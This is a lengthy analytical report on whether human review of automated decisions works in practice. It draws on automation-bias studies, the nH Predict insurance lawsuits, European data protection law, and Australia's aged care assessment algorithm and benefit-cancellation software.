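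Other experiments have found much smaller effects. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. The experts were more accurate overall with AI, but in about 7 percent of consultations they abandoned a correct judgement because of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public made an identification, saw advice from an AI, and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 9 percent of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer.

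These rates measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading. The radiologists' figures cover only the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The pathologists and cadets also formed their own views before they saw the machine's output. That may have protected them from its errors, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to prove it.

Professionals doing their normal work may also be less prone to automation bias than people in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, while most of the nine used paid online workers or unfamiliar tasks. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges in one American trial followed an algorithm's recommendations 70 percent of the time, and that several other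 studies found judges often override them. Judges, however, have secure tenure and no manager counting how often they disagree with the algorithm. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight either uses artificial laboratory tasks or is theoretical. None of these experiments took place in an insurer's claims department.

### Workload and the price of disagreeing

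Human reviewers can approve almost everything even when no software recommends it. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, an American court can check the paperwork and rule for the creditor, which is called a default judgment. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year. The files average 55 pages, and *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff attorneys have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on the requirements the researchers checked, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over.

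The research assistants who audited these files took 14.1 minutes per file. Reviewing 30,000 files a year at that pace would take 7,050 hours, or about three and a half full-time attorneys, compared with 2,000 hours, or roughly one attorney, at four minutes per file. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may issue more than a thousand erroneous judgments of this kind a year, a harm that outweighs the cost of about two and a half more attorneys.

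Time pressure also affects how people use a machine's advice. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists a time limit for half of the images. Under the limit, the pathologists relied more on the AI, and when wrong advice misled them, their estimates were further from the truth. They did not abandon correct judgements more often than they did without the limit.

Even with a reasonable workload, a reviewer may need more time to reverse a recommendation than to approve it. Suppose an insurer expects a reviewer to handle 60 claims in an eight-hour day. Approving a recommended denial takes five minutes, but reversing one takes 25 because the reviewer must write a justification and call the clinic. Approving all 60 takes five hours, which leaves enough time to reverse nine. If 12 of the recommendations are wrong, a conscientious reviewer finishes an hour late every day, while a less conscientious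 one gets used to approving three of the wrong denials to finish on time.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company emissions reports. Workers who had to enter the correct figure, rather than just mark one as wrong, made fewer corrections and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also changed fewer figures that had been right. Missing more errors in exchange for fewer needless corrections is much worse in adverse determinations, where a needless correction costs the insurer a payment it did not owe, but a missed error can leave someone without treatment or income.

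A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, though it was only £0.75. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors than those who liked it. Workers caught 82 percent of mistyped figures but only 31 percent of the errors they needed to understand the reporting rules to catch. A claims reviewer may likewise spot a wrong date but miss a misapplied exception.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

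A manager can also discourage staff from disagreeing with a tool by setting a target. The best-known allegation of this concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth. It estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital, and gives an expected discharge date. It bases these estimates on earlier patients, comparing their diagnoses, ages, living situations and physical abilities with the patient's.

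In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth had told its case managers to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the forecast. Former employees said that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. For a 20-day forecast, 1 percent is about five hours, so applying the target to each patient would leave almost no room for judgement. Applying it to the average of a caseload would be only slightly looser. Fifty patients with 20-day forecasts have a combined forecast of 1,000 days, which allows ten extra days. If one patient needs all ten, the case manager can keep a second patient longer only by sending others home earlier than forecast.

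UnitedHealth said it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions and that the forecast is a guide to the care a patient may need. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that UnitedHealth's Optum division describes nH Predict as a care-support tool and maintains that qualified physicians decide medical necessity under Medicare's rules. Even if physicians make the decisions, the reported target could still have influenced them, because case managers prepare the cases. If a target makes case managers push for discharge on the forecast date, the physician receives a file that already supports ending care and signs it without seeing the target.

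A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is consistent with the allegation, but UnitedHealthcare brought in naviHealth's staff and management along with the tool, so it is unclear which of them caused the rise.

In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of physicians' judgement to cut off care that patients needed. UnitedHealth denies this. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after 19 days and that his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year of care.

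In February 2025 the court dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. They depend on UnitedHealth's policy documents, which, as ArentFox Schiff explains, promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that these staff did not really decide, and the court does not have to determine how much rehabilitation each patient needed under Medicare's rules. If physicians signed the denials, the case may depend on how much a doctor has to do for a decision to count as the doctor's own, the same question Cigna faced over its batch signatures.

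The plaintiffs also argue that they overpaid for their insurance. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), members paid premiums partly for a promised review process and would not have paid as much had they known that nH Predict would replace it. On this theory, even members whose claims UnitedHealth paid had overpaid for their coverage. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked for permission to add the defence that courts may not second-guess rates a regulator has approved. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), the company called the central allegation false and said that lawyers had not yet questioned any witnesses under oath or argued over whether the case can proceed as a class action. A discovery order in March had required the company to hand over documents including performance reviews and pay data for case managers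 and medical directors. These could show whether the reported target existed and what happened to staff who missed it.

### Humana and Medicare's WISeR pilot

Members of Humana's Medicare Advantage plans filed a similar suit in Kentucky in December 2023, alleging that Humana also used nH Predict to end rehabilitation early, against the advice of patients' doctors. Humana has said it keeps a "human in the loop" whenever it uses AI and that coverage decisions rest on patients' needs, clinicians' judgement and Medicare's guidelines. As with UnitedHealth, the company's defence depends on what that human does.

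The US government has since introduced a similar tension into traditional Medicare. Its WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and the Medicare agency planned to run it for six years. Private contractors use AI and other software to screen requests for some treatments the agency considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician must review a request before the contractor can refuse it, but the contractor earns a share of the spending it prevents.

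If that share were 15 percent, the contractor would earn $750 by refusing a $5,000 treatment. A ten-minute review by a clinician paid $200 an hour costs $33. The contractor can easily afford the review, but it would lose the $750 whenever the clinician approved the treatment. The agency adjusts payments based on quality measures, which weakens the incentive to refuse but doesn't reverse it. A flat fee per request, whether the clinician approves or refuses, would remove that incentive.

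### When a signature changes which law applies

European data protection law gives organisations another reason to want a signature. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such decisions only with the person's explicit consent, where a contract requires it, or where legislation authorises it. Even then it must provide safeguards, which for decisions based on consent or contract include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. If an employee approves each decision, even with a click that takes a second, the organisation can argue that Article 22 does not apply and that it has none of these duties.

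In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, European data protection authorities tried to stop organizations from using token human review to avoid the rules on automated decisions. Human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning to Uber's dismissal of drivers for suspected fraud and found the company's human review little more than symbolic.

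The European Court of Justice went further in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a low score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The European Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank would say that a person had made the decision, SCHUFA would deny making one, and neither would owe the customer anything under Article 22.

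By the same logic, a vendor that scores benefit claims could be making the decisions itself, even if a caseworker signs each one. The Court did not say how often people must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it, so national courts have to decide. Records of how often staff depart from the software's scores may become evidence.

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding eligibility for public benefits, and assessing risks and setting prices in life and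 health insurance, but they do not clearly include denying health insurance claims.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but European legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses of this kind. Once they apply, awareness of automation bias will be the easiest requirement to meet on paper and probably the least useful. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training in judging AI output, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

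### Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that they share two flaws. First, people cannot do what the policies expect of them, as experiments like his own earlier ones had shown. Second, the policies make matters worse by giving false assurance. An agency can justify adopting a faulty tool by saying that a person will check the results, even if it could not defend letting the tool decide alone. If something goes wrong, the vendor and the managers can blame the employee who signed.

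Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before it adopts a tool. The public would first be able to review and reject the plan. Writing about the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly concluded that regulators should test whether human oversight prevents harm, and should not rely on it where the tests show that it fails.

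A large experiment for the European Commission supports Green's first point. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, so the human check did not help. Making the AI fairer did reduce gender bias in the results but did not eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025).

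Removing the human is not obviously better. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong nearly twice as often when the software acted alone as when an employee took part, although the cases may have differed. Oversight designed for that purpose can also outperform both the person and the machine alone. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that checks each legal requirement and shows the passage in the file on which it based its answer. In a test where 66 law students reviewed cases, those who had the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26 percent faster than those who did not.

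On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant also did slightly better than the assistant alone, the reverse of what Green and Chen found with risk scores. The difference was not statistically significant, and the task was easier to check because a student can look up the date of a last payment but not whether a defendant will miss a future court date. Green's critique is therefore strongest for predictions and weaker for findings of fact. Worledge and colleagues also tested their design before any court adopted it, as Green wants agencies to do. The two sides disagree more about whether a law should presume that oversight works than about whether it can work.

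### Remedies for rubber-stamping

Showing the evidence beside each recommendation is among the best-supported safeguards, provided it makes checking easier. General explanations of an AI's reasoning can make people more willing to accept wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. A link to the relevant sentence in the surgeon's letter meets that condition, but a list of the factors that influenced a score usually does not.

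What the software looks for also matters. The court's assistant flags reasons to refuse a judgment, which favours the defendant, who is usually absent. Students who used it caught 94 percent of the cases in which the creditor had asked for too much, while students without it caught 61 percent, though there were only 18 such cases. An insurer could likewise have its software search Helen's file for reasons to pay and show them to the reviewer before any recommendation to deny.

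Reviewers who must record their own conclusion before seeing the machine's cannot simply adopt it. In simple one-off decisions, steps like this reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, but *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such interventions failed to reduce the bias in psychiatric assessments of violence risk. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains that the strictest versions tend to improve decisions but make the software less pleasant to use, so employers can expect complaints.

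Whether reviewers see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own may matter less when the AI is accurate. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American clinicians diagnose difficult cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. The AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But this AI outscored unaided clinicians, so deferring to it usually helped, and the researchers did not plant errors in its output. An insurer that does not know how accurate its software is cannot assume it would get the same result.

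In the trial, the researchers instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. Software can give an independent second opinion only if the first opinion is left out of its input.

For Helen's claim, the reviewer could first use the file to answer whether she had a second operation, when it took place, and what the surgeon expected afterwards. The software would then show its recommendation, and any conflict with the reviewer's answers would be hard to overlook. This step is needed only when the software proposes an adverse determination, which limits the extra work.

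The experiment by Beck and colleagues implies that when one choice takes extra work, people lean towards the other. An insurer that requires a written justification only for overturning a denial therefore encourages denials. Requiring reasons whether reviewers agree or disagree with the automated decision would balance the effort, though none of these experiments tested that rule directly. *An Experimental Comparison* describes the closest evidence, a study in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken. The reasons also need to be specific, because a reviewer can paste "Criteria not met" into any claim in a second. Requiring reviewers to name the strongest fact in the patient's favour, and explain why it is not enough, would at least make them look for one.

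**Limits on workload.** An employer can time a sample of careful reviews and use the result to set a daily maximum. The Los Angeles court could do this with its 14-minute audits. Experiments show that haste worsens mistakes, but they don't establish a safe number of claims per day, which depends on the files. A limit also fails if managers keep a target that rewards reviewers for agreeing with the system. An insurer that uses forecasts like nH Predict's should not measure staff by how closely their decisions match the forecasts.

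**Warnings about doubtful recommendations.** In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT with errors planted in half of the cases. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a wide margin of error (1.4 to 13.9 points). If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green for a wrong answer, giving the reviewer even less reason to check it.

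**Checks on agreements.** Many organisations examine a decision more closely only when the reviewer and the software disagree, so they miss every case in which both are wrong in the same way. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) adds that a reviewer who can see an earlier decision may conform to it, which removes both the visible disagreement and the chance to correct the mistake. In Los Angeles, an audit of rejected requests would have had nothing to examine, because the court had rejected none of the 92.

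An insurer should have a second qualified person re-examine a random sample of the denials that reviewers have approved, without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's conclusion. If 3 percent of those denials are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one wrong denial, and a sample of 1,000 can estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. The insurer can also measure how much the recommendation influences reviewers by hiding it in some randomly chosen cases. If reviewers reach the software's result in 85 percent of those cases but approve it in 97 percent of the cases where they can see it, seeing the recommendation raises their agreement by about 12 percentage points.

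## Giving staff the power to override the result

Suppose the reviewer has read the surgeon's letter, concluded that Helen Marsh needed all twelve sessions, and wants to change the software's result. But the only button on the screen is marked "Confirm". Helen still gets ten sessions, and the insurer can truthfully tell her that a qualified person looked at her claim.

Staff can lack the power to override a result for different reasons. The law may make the software's result final. The law may allow staff to change the result, but the software may have no way to enter a different one. Or both may allow it, but nobody has told the staff. An organisation has to find out which problem it has, because the fix could be amending the law, changing the software or training staff.

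The lack of an override also hides errors. The override rate gives managers a rough idea of how often the people closest to the cases disagree with the software, but if staff cannot replace results, the rate is zero no matter how poor those results are.

Australia has recently had the problem in two opposite forms. In home care, the software has an override button, but the law bars assessors from using it to change a person's level of ongoing support. In unemployment benefits, the law let officials choose whether to cancel payments, but the software cancelled them without giving officials that choice.

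### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Older Australians who want government-funded help at home must first be assessed. Since July 2024 assessors have used the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire linked to algorithms. On 1 November 2025 a new Aged Care Act took effect, along with a home care programme called Support at Home. From that day, assessors had to accept the funding level the algorithm produced.

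An assessor visits or phones the person and records their health, mobility and circumstances. The questionnaire includes eleven standard clinical tests, such as those for memory, mobility, incontinence and depression, which assessors use as needed. Officials told a Senate inquiry that a complex assessment can take three hours and that about 24 percent of assessments are done by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

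The algorithm then works through three layers, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law. It classifies what the person can do, considers how well existing help meets their needs, and adjusts for "compounding factors" that make the case more complex than others like it. The Aged Care Rules spell out the first two layers, but they do not include the regression equations (formulas fitted to past data) used for the adjustment. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait for help.

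Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm does not use them. Suppose an assessor writes that a client's husband, who lifts her out of bed every morning, is about to have heart surgery. If no scored question captures this, her funding level stays the same. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told senators that the notes still matter because the assessor uses them to write a support plan. But the plan has to fit within the funding the algorithm has already set.

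Formally, the decision belongs to an "assessment delegate", who checks the assessor's work. Senator David Pocock asked what delegates were for if they could not change the result. Atkinson replied that they were "a point of check and balance" who made sure that assessors had filled in the tool as trained. That check can catch a wrong answer in the questionnaire, but it doesn't help a person who got an unsuitable result even though the assessor answered every question correctly. The officials could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm.

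### How assessors lost the override

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that assessors could override the tool in a small 2022 trial, and that early departmental guidance promised they would keep this power. Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove it. The department prepared its final instructions for 31 October 2025, the day before the new system began. On that day, officials were to publish a revised manual and telephone the organisations that employ assessors.

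The override button stayed in the software. Assessors may use it to recommend short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a residential home, but not to move someone from one level of ongoing home support to the next. The system prompts them for a reason when they use it. The department planned to monitor overrides and to deal with any that broke the guidance through its management of the assessment organisations' contracts, although it promised a "supportive and educational approach". Those contracts are worth $1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. An organisation that wants to keep its contract may therefore discourage even permitted overrides.

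Officials also prepared an answer for anyone who asked how they knew the algorithm would be right without an assessor's judgement. They would say that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments and that assessors still used their judgement when filling in the questionnaire. The 22,002 assessments came from a three-month trial in 2023. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data, mainly to judge whether they could support a system running alongside human funding decisions. Taylor Fry wrote that it was outside its scope to examine whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision maker.

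The trial also produced little data on some of the tests. Fewer than 3 percent of participants, or at most 660 people, took each of the incontinence and depression tests, probably because the others did not meet the criteria for them. Assessors rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

A critic writing in Aged Care Insite argues that each of the eleven tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines the tests. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so this claim is hard to judge without data. The critic's more serious complaint is that no studies have examined how well these combined assessments predict the services people use and how they fare.

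### The rise in review requests

A person who disagrees with their funding level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Liao reports 989 requests for review since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. If the 989 requests cover the seven months to early June, the monthly rate was about ten times that of 2024–25.

By early June the department had finalised 606 requests. Reviewers confirmed 92 decisions and changed 132, people withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The other 65 are unexplained. Reviewers changed 22 percent of all finalised requests, but 59 percent of the 224 decisions they are known to have confirmed or changed. Earlier figures given to the Senate inquiry showed a lower rate, with 24 changes among 181 finalised reviews, or 13 percent.

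None of these percentages is the algorithm's error rate. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and at that pace fewer than 1 percent of people asked for a review. Publicity may have prompted some of the increase, and many people with a poor result may not have known they could object or may have been too ill to. The increase is still a good reason to investigate the tool.

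### The inquiries and the promised exception

In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into automated aged care assessments. Australia's Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed the inquiry and stressed the need for human oversight, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

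The government made some concessions before the inquiry ended. On 3 June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed care. It also changed the rules for correcting mistakes in assessments. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) called this insufficient and cited a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during the ten-month wait the algorithm had assigned him.

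On 2 July the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said that an assessment organisation could refer a case to the "system governor", the head of the department, if it believed the tool had not catered for someone's needs. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reports that Rae expected this to apply to a small number of people whose circumstances do not "fit neatly into a framework". Liao describes a more limited new pathway, in which assessors may revise the answers they enter but the algorithm still sets the person's funding level.

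The opposition, the Greens and Pocock wanted more, and their bill would let qualified assessors vary the result when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong. It would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give a right of reassessment to anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believes the algorithm's result was wrong. According to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

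In a report on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman confirmed that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, even when they consider a result clinically inappropriate. The department had also not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review and published rules, and the other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

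The department defended its preparation by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain why critics say that nobody trialled the algorithm while the department says it ran thousands of trials. The 2023 trial tested the questions and collected data for building a classification system, but it did not test what would happen when the finished algorithm set people's funding and nobody could correct it.

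The Ombudsman's finding is about how the department ran the system. The Ombudsman did not examine how often the algorithm's clinical results were wrong, and the finding would stand even if the algorithm were very accurate. With 200,000 assessments a year, even if 99 percent of results were suitable, 2,000 people would still get unsuitable results that their assessors could see but not change.

The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation but did not accept it, and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. In November a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee's interim report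 found that flawed scoring delays care and pushes people into hospitals and residential homes too early. The Ombudsman's inquiry did not test the scores, so it can neither confirm nor contradict that finding. Yesil adds that an override would not fix the faults in the scoring.

The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The independent review could provide the missing error rate if clinicians assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results.

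### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australians on unemployment benefits must look for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Since July 2018 the government has enforced these duties through the Targeted Compliance Framework, which runs mostly on software. A person who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, and two checks on whether they can do the tasks, the person enters the "penalty zone", where they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. After a third, their payment stops, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

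Jobseekers have little to fall back on. A single adult in Australia needs about $978 a fortnight to stay above the poverty line, according to research cited in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). In 2025 the full benefit for a person with a partner was $715.10 a fortnight, so someone who lost it for four weeks lost about $1,430.

An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, looked into each failure in the penalty zone and decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the person had none for a third failure, the law required the agency to cancel the payment. When the official recorded that failure, the software cancelled the payment immediately. Automating the cancellation was sensible because the official had nothing left to decide.

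In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may", so an official who found no reasonable excuse now also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response for that person. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. The software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure. Officials did not consider whether cancellation was right either, because neither agency had revised its procedures to mention it.

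The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations developed the amendment itself. It told the Ombudsman that the new wording was meant to reflect existing practice, so it had not planned any changes. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording would mean. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" in April 2021 and described a meeting as "critically important". Four days later, after that meeting, the department wrote that, as it understood, no effects on Services Australia had been identified. The Ombudsman saw no record of how Services Australia had reached that view.

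The same 2022 law required the head of the department to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on natural justice, human rights, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. The department drafted the framework and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023, then delayed it to keep it consistent with government-wide rules on automation that were still being prepared. More than three years after the law passed, the framework was still not in place. The Ombudsman pointed out that the department could have made the rules and revised them later.

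Both agencies had quality checks, but none caught the error. The department tested whether its software followed its business rules, but those rules still reflected the old law. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported its decisions, but its staff believed that it supported automatic cancellation. A test based on the wording of the Act would have found the fault in minutes. The tester would have entered a third failure with no excuse, tried to keep the payment running, and found that the software didn't allow it.

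Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024, but it did not pause these cancellations until 4 July. The Ombudsman accepted that the right course in September 2023 was unclear, but concluded that the department knew enough to act once it had the draft. By waiting, the department had left jobseekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

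The unlawful cancellations affected 964 people. (Some copies of the Ombudsman's report print "9642" because the number runs into the mark for footnote 2.) If the cancellations were spread evenly over the 27 months, they would have affected about 36 people a month, or roughly 350 during the ten months of delay. Another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically after the July pause, under a separate power that covers people who fail to get back in touch within four weeks. The department did not pause those cancellations until 24 September.

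Nobody knows how many of the 964 would have kept their payments if an official had considered whether to cancel them. Some may have had no case for leniency. The Ombudsman found the decisions unlawful, even where cancellation would have been reasonable, because no one had exercised the discretion Parliament had given.

The department accepted all the recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five addressed to it. The department acknowledged that it had not properly translated the law into its decisions and software, and began reviewing each cancellation and paying compensation. In a separate review completed in June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound, and found that repeated changes had made the software increasingly unstable.

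The Ombudsman's second report was planned to examine whether the process leading to cancellation was fair, what part private employment services played in it, and whether the remedies were adequate. It was published on 9 December 2025, and the department accepted the recommendations that concerned it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025). Temporary suspensions are still in dispute. In *Ministers must answer why Social Services keep breaking the law* (2026), the Australian Greens put them at more than a hundred thousand a month and object that nobody has been able to confirm that the framework is lawful.

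### Whether discretion brings back inconsistency and bias

The Australian government had a serious reason for removing the override from home care. Greg Pugh, a senior health department official, told senators that under the old system people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved roughly 20 to 25 percent of home care packages at the highest level, but as many as 60 percent in some jurisdictions. Some people received more than they needed, and unspent funds reached $4 billion. Because the budget is limited, money given to a person who does not need it cannot go to someone still waiting.

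These figures make inconsistency likely, but they don't measure it, because some areas may have had older or sicker applicants. A better test would count how often two assessors agree after seeing the same people independently. The unspent money is also weak evidence against assessors' judgement, since people may leave funds unspent when they cannot find a provider.

Studies of other systems give some support to both sides. In Kentucky, judges setting bail received a risk score and a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Alex Albright (2019) found that judges overrode this recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that used a test to rank applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often overrode the ranking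 hired workers who left sooner.

Evidence from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supports letting staff override the result. Staff there see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) later compared staff decisions there with what the algorithm alone would have done. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation was 9 percent under the staff's decisions, and would have been 20 percent under the algorithm alone.

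The results may have differed because of what the staff knew. The hotline workers had details of the call that the score did not include, while a hiring manager may have had little more than an impression from an interview. If so, an override is most useful when staff have relevant information that the software lacks. Australian home care is a good example, since an assessor may spend three hours with a person and write notes that the algorithm never uses.

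Removing the override also leaves assessors with a good deal of discretion. They still judge whether a person can shower "with some help" or only "with a lot", and two of them may answer differently, so results can still vary with the assessor. The department told senators that the tool is only as strong as the information entered into it. An assessor who thinks a result is too low may be tempted to go back and choose the more severe answer, whereas an open override at least lets a manager see the disagreement.

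Consistency means treating like cases alike. Giving two women with identical scores the same funding is consistent if the scores cover everything that matters. But if one woman's husband is about to go into hospital and the tool does not ask about it, the women get the same funding despite having different needs.

### Designs for override

An organisation does not have to choose between a fixed result and complete freedom. The table compares four designs, which it can also combine.

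| Design | How a result changes | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | The assessor enters a different result | Fast, and uses what the assessor knows | Results vary with the assessor, and nobody learns why |
| Override with written reasons | The assessor enters a different result and explains it | Managers can check the reasons and find gaps in the software | The extra work discourages overrides, or staff paste in stock phrases |
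| Escalation to a panel | The assessor refers the case and others decide | Similar cases go to the same few people | Delay, too few referrals, and a panel that has never met the person |
| Override only in the person's favour | The assessor can raise support or stop a penalty, but not the reverse | An override cannot leave the person worse off | Higher costs, and possibly longer waits for others |

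The Senate bill comes closest to letting staff override results freely, although it would require a clinical judgement that the result is wrong. The Ombudsman's proposal is similar but would limit overrides to results that are clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The government has chosen escalation instead of an override.

Written reasons are the easiest addition for Australia, because the tool already prompts assessors for one whenever they use the button. Reasons can also help improve the algorithm. If assessors could have overridden priority ratings, and fifty of them had written "motor neurone disease" in the same month, the department might have found that fault well before June 2026. A busy assessor may accept a doubtful result to avoid typing a reason, but asking for only a sentence about the decisive fact keeps the burden small. In the Allegheny study, staff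 resisted wrong scores even where an override needed a supervisor's approval, so a modest hurdle need not make the power useless.

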